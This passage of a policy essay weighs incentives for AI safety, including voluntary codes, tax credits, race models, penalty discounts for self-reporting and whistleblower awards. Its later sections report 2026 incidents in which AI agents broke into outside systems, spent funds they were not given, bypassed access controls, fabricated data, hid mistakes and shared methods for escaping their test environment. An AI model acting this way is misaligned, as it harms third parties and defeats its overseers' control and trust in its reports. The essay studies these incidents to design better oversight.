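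Other chemical companies also had a stake in preventing accidents. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one company hurt the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up a self-regulatory body. The body may have made investors expect safer plants, or it may have been good at public relations.

Requiring outside audits of a code that nobody checks may not reduce pollution or accidents. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant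 effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies might have missed small effects. But because the code has no pollution targets, a company can pass an audit without polluting less.

The trade association's figures can't show how much of any change came from the code, because they lack a comparison with similar companies outside the programme. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports a 45% fall in sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants, while the number of facilities reporting those pollutants grew by 14%. It also reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits.

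The government did give members one concrete benefit. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that OSHA made fewer planned inspections of participants in Responsible Care, and that those inspections may have been more lenient. If members really had fewer accidents, it made sense for OSHA to inspect other companies instead. But an environmental regulator that relied on membership in the same way would have been lenient with companies that polluted no less than others.

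King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. One scholar of the industry considers the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, they competed less fiercely than chemical companies, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete much harder than nuclear power stations did, and no regulator in the United States has comparable power over them.

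### Having a good management system

Certifying a management system requires examining the company first. OSHA has run the Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982 to honour workplaces with exemplary safety systems. Three to five officials usually spend about four days at a site before admitting it, and they return to sites in the top category every three to five years. Members receive public recognition and are exempt from routine inspections, though inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a complaint.

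OSHA officials said the best measure of the programme's success was that members' injury rates were about 50% below their industry averages. But a site needed a relatively low injury rate to join. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that OSHA had never compared members with similar workplaces outside the programme. OSHA had paid the polling company Gallup to study the programme's effect, but only 34% of the sites completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers.

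The reported injury rates were doubtful. Of the sampled sites with usable data, 35% reported rates that differed from those OSHA's reviewers noted for the same period. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7.

OSHA was also slow to take the honour away. Between January 2003 and August 2008, workers died at 30 member sites. OSHA placed five on probation, five withdrew, 17 stayed in until their next scheduled review, and three were still awaiting the results of an investigation. One of the 17 had three fatal accidents in that time. Another site kept its place in the top category after inspectors found seven serious violations connected with a death.

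OSHA generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, but many of the problems persisted. Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) counted 157 sites with injury rates above their industry's average and another 79 that inspectors had cited for serious, wilful or repeated violations. These sites made up 13% of members, and most remained in the programme. Under OSHA's policy, a site with high injury rates could stay for up to six years.

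OSHA replied that most members had exemplary systems, and that an above-average injury rate doesn't necessarily mean a site is failing to protect its workers. The second point is fair for small workplaces, where two unlucky accidents can double the rate. It is weaker for sites with serious violations, because an inspector had found a specific fault at each one.

OSHA had wanted the programme to grow, and membership roughly doubled between 2003 and 2008. Officials who have promised more members have a reason not to expel existing ones. GAO also warned that running the programme used staff who could have been checking other workplaces, so even a reward of fewer inspections takes staff time.

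In the Canadian provinces of Alberta and British Columbia, an employer that passes an audit of its safety management can earn a rebate on its workers' compensation premiums as well as a Certificate of Recognition. The rebate may persuade a careless firm to set up a proper system, but it is most attractive to firms that would pass without changing anything. It also rewards firms for having procedures, whether or not injuries fall, unless the insurer adds a separate condition on injuries.

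An AI regulator has little reason to copy the inspection exemption. There are few enough developers for it to inspect them all, and a developer that had earned an exemption could build a dangerous model without anyone examining it.

### Achieving a result

Workers' compensation insurance is a long-running example of payment by results. Under experience rating, an employer whose workers make fewer or cheaper claims pays a lower premium. The *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and strong evidence that actual citations and penalties do. These grades describe the number, quality and consistency of the studies, so they don't mean fines have a larger effect. Few researchers had studied premiums, and most of those had used crude measures.

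An employer can also lower its premium by keeping injuries out of the record. If a claim for a broken wrist would raise the premium by $20,000, a manager can save money by paying the worker's $3,000 medical bill and asking the worker not to report the injury. Researchers who count injuries from the same claims will then record an improvement in safety.

The Institute for Work & Health, which carried out the review, notes that insurers across Canada and the United States widely use experience rating, which bases an employer's premiums on its past claims. Insurers couldn't yet do this well for frontier AI developers, because they would have almost no record of catastrophic losses. They could base premiums on smaller incidents, but this would reward developers for reporting fewer incidents or no longer looking for them.

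A government should therefore pay only for results that the company doesn't report itself. Gujarat's auditors earned bonuses based on repeat measurements by other people, and a developer could earn a reward when outsiders test its model without warning and fail to break its safeguards. The testers would have to change the questions each time. They would also have to compare models with similar abilities, since a weak model can pass a test of dangerous knowledge because it doesn't know anything dangerous.

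### Paying for safety work

A tax credit is easier to administer because it pays for spending, which appears in a company's accounts. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes one among several positive incentives for AI safety. Its model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which offered American drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs followed. Arbel argues that those companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. A credit for safety research could likewise change where a research director assigns a team of engineers.

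The cost depends heavily on how legislators write the credit. Suppose a developer already spends $100 million a year on safety research, and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $110 million. If the credit covers all safety spending, the government pays $22 million for $10 million of extra work. If it covers only the increase, the government pays $2 million. But the second version gives nothing to a developer that was spending generously from the start, and it encourages companies to understate their earlier spending.

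Defining safety research is harder still. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it will certainly also help sell the model. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise simply because models become more capable, and he calls the difficulty of distinguishing safety gains from capability gains the most serious objection. He and a co-author have designed audits to address it. He also argues that developers would be irrational to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to misuse a modest subsidy.

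A company could simply have an accountant reclassify some existing projects to qualify for a subsidy, and could defend each choice honestly. A subsidy too small to be worth that trouble probably wouldn't change what a developer with billions in revenue decides to research.

Economists object more generally that paying companies to do less harm can increase an industry's total pollution, even if each factory pollutes less than before. A fine and a subsidy can give a factory the same reason to clean up its next ton of waste, but the fine makes owning the factory less profitable, while the subsidy makes it more profitable. The subsidy therefore keeps open factories that should have closed and may attract new ones.

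The same thing could happen with AI models. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $20 million, not counting the $30 million cost of safety tests. If the developer must pay for the tests itself, it will drop the model. If the government pays half, the developer makes $5 million and releases the model, which may still carry risks that the tests missed.

This objection applies much less to research that every developer can use. A company that finds a better way to detect deception in models pays the whole cost, but its rivals can copy the method once it is public, so companies will do too little of this research without help. Governments have good reason to pay for shared methods and tools, provided the developer publishes them, and to let developers pay for testing their own products. A credit for computing power that a developer gives to independent researchers would also be easier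 to audit than one for its internal projects.

### Whether rewards work better than punishments

Laboratory experiments suggest that rewards and punishments work well together. In *The Carrot or the Stick* (2003), James Andreoni, William Harbaugh and Lise Vesterlund had one participant divide a sum of money with another. Depending on the version of the game, the second participant could spend some of their own money to reward the first, punish them, do either, or do neither. The option to reward alone had little influence on how generously people shared, the option to punish alone had somewhat more, and having both options had a dramatic effect.

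In a 2011 meta-analysis of many such experiments, Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange found that rewards and punishments both increased cooperation, with no statistically clear difference between them. The participants were mostly people playing for small sums, and a company's board may respond differently. Using both still makes sense for safety rules, because a fine can enforce the minimum and a reward can encourage work beyond it.

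These games leave out the race between developers, in which a careful developer may lose to a careless one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical model of such a race, and *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds rewards and punishments. The model uses no data from real companies and is useful mainly for showing which assumptions favour which policy.

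Two developers race towards a large prize in a series of rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*. The first to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they tie. An unsafe winner suffers a disaster with probability *p* and loses everything.

Suppose an unsafe developer is one and a half times as fast as a safe one and has a 60% chance of disaster. If a safe developer that wins the whole prize earns 100 per round, an unsafe winner earns 150 because it finishes sooner. But it keeps its winnings only 40% of the time, so it averages 60 per round. The table shows a developer's average earnings, leaving out the small costs and revenues along the way.

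| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, each earns 30 instead of the 50 it would earn if both were safe. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Scholz saw between a company and its regulator.

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones whenever *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, or 33% in this example. But developers in the model copy whoever is doing well, and this leads them to choose safety only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Above 78%, the risk of disaster is enough to keep them safe. Between 33% and 78%, they need an outside incentive. Below 33%, the developers as a group gain from racing, even after accounting for the disasters.

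In the 2020 version, a safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. In the range where developers need an incentive to act safely, punishment generally reduces unsafe behaviour at least as well as reward, even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. Reward does better only when it is large and speeds up the recipient much more than it slows the giver.

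Below 33%, strong punishment can do damage by stopping risk-taking that would have benefited the group. Rewards don't have this drawback. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment may be the stronger tool when the danger is clearly high.

That advice depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the main version of the model, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, and an extension in the 2019 paper spreads the harm only to other developers. Suppose a disaster also does the public harm equal to a hundred times the value of the prize. With the same speeds, safe development is then better for society whenever the chance of disaster exceeds about 0.3%. Frontier AI laws exist to prevent harm to outsiders, so uncertainty about the risk is a much weaker reason to rely on rewards alone than it is in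 the model.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a related model with a more hopeful conclusion about promises. Developers in the model choose whether to pledge safety, and only those that break a pledge are punished. Where developers need an incentive to act safely, this produces more safety than punishment without pledges, and it does so without interfering in low-risk races. The pledges need penalties behind them, which the White House accord lacks. Most of the developers willing to pledge also behave safely only if their rival has pledged too. A real developer might likewise accept strict limits more readily if its rival had accepted them.

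In the race model, faster evaluation is also a reward, though governments have mostly overlooked it. In the earlier example, a four-week lead was worth $200 million to a developer, or $50 million a week. A regulator could finish evaluating models a week sooner for companies that kept complete records and did well in their last unannounced tests. It would have to do this by assigning more evaluators, because running fewer tests would be dangerous. Five more people for a few weeks would cost the public far less than a $50 million tax credit.

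### The case for "catalytic regulation"

Arbel calls the whole set of incentives catalytic regulation. Besides tax credits, it includes government purchasing, tax breaks for customers who buy safe AI, and public honours. His most practical argument is that legislators who won't restrict American companies in a race with China might still vote to help them become safer. He also argues that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules, and that paying for research now would make later mandates better. Once leading developers adopt a practice, courts could treat it as the standard of reasonable care and hold other developers to it.

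He expects incentives to work in places inspectors can't reach. Every American developer has employees who care strongly about safety, and a reward would strengthen their position in arguments with colleagues. This is plausible, and something similar may have happened to the staff of equal-opportunity offices. But the reward would help safety staff in this way only if they, rather than the lawyers or the tax department, do the work that earns it.

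Arbel's evidence on honours is weaker. He cites the 50% lower injury rates among members of the Voluntary Protection Programs as a sign that recognition works, although GAO had explained years earlier why that figure couldn't show this. He also cites the nuclear industry's institute as a case where a safety culture came before regulation, but King and Lenox suggest that the institute succeeded partly because a regulator could punish its members.

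Some workplaces kept their OSHA honours after deaths and serious violations, which casts doubt on Arbel's claim that prestige can't be reliably faked. The medal he proposes for AI safety should be harder to devalue, because a president would award only about three a year and winners would have to publish some of their methods or tools, so other researchers could check whether they worked. He also proposes a public league table of safety scores, but this would be easier to game because developers could train their models for the tests.

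Government purchasing is a stronger incentive. Under Arbel's proposal, developers that demonstrate leadership in safety would get priority for federal contracts, quicker security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Officials could write safety conditions into a contract and test the product before paying, without waiting for Congress to pass a safety law. They could also stop buying if the product got worse, which is easier than proving a violation in court.

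However, a ministry buying the most capable model to meet an urgent need may overlook poor test results or object to a safeguard that gets in its way. The officials who judge whether a developer meets the conditions should therefore not work for that ministry. The conditions should also cover how the company trains and uses its models internally, which tests of the finished product would miss.

The tax break for customers would be expensive. Arbel suggests that businesses might receive a credit of, say, 10% when they use a certified AI service. At that rate, a developer's qualifying sales of $10 billion a year would cost taxpayers $1 billion a year, and part of that money would just encourage people to use more AI. The credit could influence foreign developers that want American customers, as tax breaks for efficient appliances once influenced foreign manufacturers. But AI services would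 be harder to certify than refrigerators, whose electricity use officials can measure. Nobody can yet reliably measure one of the properties Arbel lists for certification, resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only acts as if it shares its developer's aims.

### Legal protection for publishing a plan

A safe harbour can be worth more to a developer than any of these payments, and at first it costs the treasury nothing. The Illinois bill introduced in February would protect any developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless the developer caused harm intentionally or recklessly. Its supporters can argue that the bill would lead more developers to publish their plans, and that without it the threat of ruinous lawsuits might drive away careful companies too.

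The safe harbour is worth most to the most dangerous companies. Suppose a disaster would cost any developer $20 billion in damages. A careful developer with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing one this year would save $2 million on average from the safe harbour, while a careless developer with a one-in-a-hundred chance would save $200 million. Both can qualify by publishing similar documents, and once they do, the prospect of damages no longer gives either a financial reason to reduce its risk. Responsible Care offered a much smaller reward and still attracted the dirtier companies.

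Legislators could make a safe harbour less generous and harder for a careless company to earn. It might cap damages instead of abolishing them, apply only to risks that an independent evaluator had examined before release, and lapse if the developer ignored what the evaluator found. Victims of an unforeseen disaster might still go uncompensated for losses above the cap, so the government would have to decide in advance whether to pay them.

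### Lighter treatment for signing the EU Code

The European Union already rewards developers that join its Code of Practice with an easier way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and possibly with fewer requests for information. Article 101 of the Act also requires the European Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Signing the Code is as easy as joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, but the Code is backed by enforcement that Responsible Care lacked. The Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign, and the Commission can inspect a signatory's models and fine it. The Code also asks for specific actions, such as giving outside evaluators enough time with a model, so officials can check more than whether a company has a policy.

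The reward could still go wrong, as OSHA's planned inspections may have, if officials come to treat a signature as evidence of safety. Nearly all the relevant companies have signed, so a signature hardly distinguishes the careful ones from the rest. The Commission could limit the benefit to paperwork by letting signatories file one set of documents in an agreed format. It could ignore signatures when choosing which models to evaluate.

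A company that signed the Code and then skipped the tests it had promised shouldn't pay a lower fine than a company that never promised them. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments but doesn't say that they must always lower the fine. The Commission could announce that it will give credit only for commitments a company has kept, before any developer asks for a lower fine because it signed.

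## Encourage companies to report their own failures

A government can also reward a company for reporting its own failures, which gives the regulator information it would struggle to get any other way. In June 2026, an OpenAI model under test spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company didn't find out until September. An inspector who read the logs from ten random days would probably have missed the incident.

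Early reports also limit damage. If a model has stolen passwords, the victim can change them before anyone else uses them, and other developers can check their own systems for the same weakness. But reporting a failure often means admitting wrongdoing, and a company that expects a heavy fine for that has good reason not to report.

### When a confession pays

Suppose the full fine for a violation is *F* and the chance that the regulator catches a company that stays silent is *p*. A company that reports itself pays a share *s* of the full fine. Staying silent costs *pF* on average, while reporting costs *sF* for certain. A company that cares only about money therefore reports when *s* is no greater than *p*.

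This condition comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), which added self-reporting to Becker's model of deterrence. The table applies it to a $10 million fine and a 40% chance of detection.

| Share of the fine after a report | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | What the company does | Gain needed to make the violation profitable |
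|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $7 million | $4 million | Stays silent | More than $4 million |
| 40% | $4 million | $4 million | Reports | More than $4 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $4 million | Reports | More than $1 million |

When *s* equals *p*, the company expects to pay $4 million whether it reports or not, so the discount doesn't make violations more attractive. The regulator gets the report without spending anything to catch that company. At exactly 40% the company is indifferent, so a regulator would choose a slightly lower share. A share of 10% also produces reports, but a company that stood to gain $2 million would break the rule, confess and keep half the gain.

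In this model, a larger fine doesn't discourage reporting by itself, because it raises the costs of reporting and staying silent in the same proportion. It does discourage reporting if it leads the company to hide violations better. If the fine rises to $30 million and the company responds by keeping fewer records, so that *p* falls to 20%, staying silent costs $6 million on average, while reporting at the old 40% share would cost $12 million.

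The American state AI laws offer no discount for self-reporting, so *s* is 100%. They do add a separate penalty for failing to report certain incidents, which raises the expected cost of staying silent. If California could fine a developer $1 million for breaking its safety framework and another $1 million for hiding the resulting incident, a developer with a 40% chance of being caught would pay $800,000 on average by staying silent, still less than the $1 million it would pay by reporting.

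Reporting a violation can cost a company far more than the regulator's fine. Suppose news of the violation also leads to $10 million in lawsuits and lost business. A company that stays silent then has a 40% chance of losing $20 million, an expected loss of $8 million, while a company that reports loses $10 million even if the regulator waives the whole fine. OpenAI faces a class action and a state lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, so its rivals' lawyers are probably aware of this problem.

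Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why violators stay silent in practice. The discount may be too small, a company may underestimate its chance of being caught, or it may not know that it has broken a rule. Some companies also know that their own violation is unlikely to be detected. A 40% share might persuade a developer to report an incident that a victim is likely to notice, but not one recorded only in the developer's own logs, where the chance of detection might be 5%. Better inspection remedies this by raising *p* for the incidents that companies can most easily hide.

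### What companies confessed to the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered such a discount since 1995 under its Audit Policy. Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* explains that the agency reduces or waives civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented self-audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days. The discount applies to the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. The agency can still collect the money the company saved by breaking the rule, so the company in the earlier example could not confess and keep its profit.

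In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Facilities were also more likely to do so if they had been promised immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the condition above, since enforcement raises a company's estimate of *p* and immunity lowers *s*.

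*Corporate self policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase use of the policy. It compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had not used the policy but that regulators had caught breaking the law. Regulators usually find violations by inspecting or investigating, so the comparison companies had probably received more attention than average, which could hide an effect of inspections on disclosure.

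The same study also found that companies were more likely to use the policy to disclose reporting violations, such as late or missing paperwork, than more serious emissions or permit violations. An AI regulator with a similar policy could receive many reports of late documents but very few of serious failures, such as escaped models.

Regulators tend to trust companies more after they report their own violations, so it also matters whether those companies improve. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators shifted enforcement effort away from these facilities, and the improvement suggests this was justified.

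*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, the working-paper version (Toffel and Short, 2008), found this only at facilities with clean records. Those facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators gave them what the paper calls an "inspection holiday". Facilities with poor records showed no significant improvement, and regulators kept watching them about as closely as before. Toffel and Short argue that confessing is a more believable sign of good intentions than joining a voluntary programme, because confessing has a downside for the company.

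Other evidence is less favourable. Among 178 chemical plants, those that used the Audit Policy had similar trends in toxic emissions to those that didn't, and formal enforcement action was the best predictor of reductions. The two results are compatible if plants prevented accidental releases without changing their routine emissions. None of these studies assigned facilities to the policy at random, so conscientious managers may explain both the self-reporting and the later improvement.

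An AI regulator has as little reason to copy this break from inspections as it has to copy OSHA's inspection exemption for workplaces it honours, because a developer that reports a small failure may have a larger one it hasn't found.

### How pilots report their mistakes

Aviation offers stronger protection to people who report mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

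The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in 1976. It removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and it now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

A pilot who files a report within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension for an accidental violation, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, and conduct that shows the pilot isn't qualified to fly. It also excludes pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. A separate FAA programme lets airlines avoid civil penalties if they report a violation before the agency learns of it, stop it immediately and make a lasting fix.

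The number of reports doesn't measure how many accidents the system has prevented. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to want hazards fixed, because they are on board. An AI company that reports a near miss mostly protects other people and may help a competitor.

NASA's method of removing names would work poorly for AI too. Any of hundreds of thousands of pilots could have filed an anonymous report, but only a few companies could have filed one about agents escaping from a very large training run. A neutral body could still collect reports of near misses and warn other developers, provided the law stopped it from sharing the reports with prosecutors. In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with other state agencies.

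### Injuries missing from the records

Workers may be less likely to report injuries when they could be punished for them. *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries among Union Carpenters* (2013), a survey of about 1,000 apprentice carpenters by Hester Lipscomb and colleagues, found that injury reporting was about half as common where employers disciplined workers for getting hurt. Prizes for low injury counts had little connection with reporting. The threat of punishment may therefore matter more than the loss of a bonus, though the survey can't prove that either changed behaviour.

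Employers have reasons to keep injuries out of the records, including insurance premiums that rise with claims. American employers generally don't have to log an injury that needs only first aid. For a 2009 report on the accuracy of OSHA's records, GAO surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third said company officials or workers had pressured them to give less treatment than an injury needed so that it wouldn't go in the log.

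A developer could discourage reports in the same way, for example by firing an engineer whose experiment escaped by accident or by linking executives' bonuses to a low incident count. Its safety team would know less about its models, and the company could not report failures it never learned about. A regulator should therefore ask how a developer treats staff who report problems, and be suspicious of a record with no incidents.

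### Why the 2026 intrusions fell outside California's law

Under SB 53, companies have fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident. According to Pho, the state said the Hugging Face hack didn't meet the reporting threshold, and the definitions make the reason fairly clear.

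| What a developer must report | How the Hugging Face hack compares |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or unauthorised access or changes to them, resulting in death or injury | The agents broke into another company's systems, with no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The known damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe |
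| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injuries |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The closest match, but only if the agents deceived OpenAI and the risk of catastrophe rose materially |

The Assembly Committee notes that legislators narrowed some of these categories late in the process to cover only incidents that cause harm. As a result, if a foreign spy stole a model's weights, the developer might not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Aviation's reporting system, by contrast, mainly collects near misses. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead.

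In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents under the proposal, and that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to request changes to the law. The proposal would cover conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

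The word "could" is an improvement because it would cover near misses. But the conduct has to threaten both security controls and confidential information, which would exclude much of what OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Agents that filled a public website with thousands of messages didn't need to break through its security, and the model that spent money from the cryptocurrency wallet had found the wallet's details published openly. A broader rule could cover any case in which a model acts on an outside system without permission, with a short form for trivial cases to limit officials' paperwork.

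Europe has a similar gap. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but they don't cover this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI's agents filled DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, with messages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The agents used the posts to share answers to the tasks OpenAI had set and to exchange methods for escaping their test environment. They first managed to post on 24 May. Someone using OpenAI's network began browsing the site on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day.

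The public learned about OpenAI's "wiki incident" in September, when outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages and published them. OpenAI confirmed it a day later. Reuters reports in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) that the company had known for weeks and kept it secret during the fallout from the Hugging Face hack.

OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as a research question to write up in technical publications. In contrast, it had handled the Hugging Face hack as a security incident and disclosed it quickly. The explanation is plausible, but it shows how much disclosure depends on which team at a company receives the first report. A research team may see just an interesting result where a security team would follow its procedure for telling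 victims.

Later that month, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that in these incidents agents had made up data, hidden mistakes, and moved files onto the public internet without permission. By mid-October, OpenAI's public list had grown to 19.

The list contains details that an inspector could not easily have obtained. In one case, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. A second model, which graded the work, didn't consistently mark the behaviour as a problem, and this could have taught the first model to repeat it. Other developers can now check whether their own graders make the same mistake. OpenAI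 says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

The list's main weakness is delay. Forlini found that most of the incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. All four incidents it added in October dated from June, and the company had learned of three of them only in August or September. OpenAI also decides what goes on the list, how serious each case is and how much to reveal. It didn't name the government website, for example. California alleges in its lawsuit that the list leaves out most of the company's losses of control.

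The Australian government also learned late that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened in June, but the government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by the end of September, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations affected by its models.

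If OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach in June, a fifteen-day deadline would have given Australia about two more months to respond. If OpenAI discovered it only in September, the deadline would have made no difference, because it runs from the day of discovery. Such a deadline gives careless companies an advantage, because they discover fewer failures and their time to report starts later. OpenAI's proposal to require developers to monitor their models would help, and the regulator could also penalise a developer for missing what reasonable monitoring would have caught.

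### Employees who report what the company won't

Employees can report a failure that their company has decided to hide, which makes hiding it riskier. If a dozen engineers know about an escaped model, executives have to consider that any of them might call the attorney general. If that raises the chance of detection from 20% to 40%, the regulator can double the fine for a company that confesses and still expect it to come forward.

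SB 53 protects only some of these engineers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments removed contractors and limited coverage to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who happened to notice strange traffic from a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law.

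Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority over the problem, but it doesn't mention private evaluators. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the employees confirmed having been OpenAI's contact with the outside groups Redwood Research and METR during reviews of the Hugging Face hack.

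OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Its *Raising Concerns Policy* has sections on AI safety concerns, reporting outside the company and protection from retaliation. Whoever was right, staff at every developer will now be more hesitant to talk to an evaluator. Lawmakers could add licensed evaluators to the list of protected recipients and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.

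An employee who is protected from being fired for reporting is still worse off than one who says nothing, because other companies may not want to hire a known whistleblower. Some American laws therefore require the government to pay whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers.

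Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where these awards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so the awards may not explain the whole gap.

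The state AI laws would need a different formula. A 30% share of California's $1 million maximum fine is $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher earns in a year. Legislators could instead set a fixed award of several million dollars and pay for it with a levy on developers. The award should also depend on how early and how useful the report was, because a percentage of the fine would tempt an employee to wait until a small problem became a large one.

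Awards could also damage trust inside a company if engineers suspected one another of collecting evidence for a payment. To reduce this risk, an employee who first reports a failure internally should keep the right to an award if the company does nothing within, say, thirty days. This gives the company time to report the failure itself before the employee reports it externally.

### Leniency for the report, liability for the harm

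A company that receives a reduced penalty for reporting its own failure should still be held responsible for it. The Audit Policy excludes violations that cause serious actual harm, and aviation's protections exclude accidents and deliberate acts. These exclusions are harder to apply to AI, because the most harmful incidents are the ones officials most urgently need to hear about. A developer whose model has just broken into a hospital network should still have a reason to tell the regulator immediately.

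The law can preserve that reason by reducing only the fine, and only for a prompt report. Kaplow and Shavell advise large discounts for people who confess while the authorities have little evidence, and small ones for people who confess after the evidence has piled up. For a frontier developer, the schedule might look like this:

| What the developer does | Share of the fine it pays |
|---|---|
| Reports within 72 hours of discovery, before any outsider has noticed | 20% |
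| Reports later, but still before any outsider has noticed | 50% |
| Reports after a victim, employee or official has raised the problem | 90% |
| Hides the incident | 100%, plus a separate fine for hiding it |

These percentages are illustrative. The 20% share would lead developers to report only if they thought they had at least a 20% chance of being caught. If confessing hurt them in other ways, the share would have to be even lower or the chance of being caught higher. OpenAI would have benefited little under this schedule from disclosing the Hugging Face hack, because it learned of the attack from the victim.

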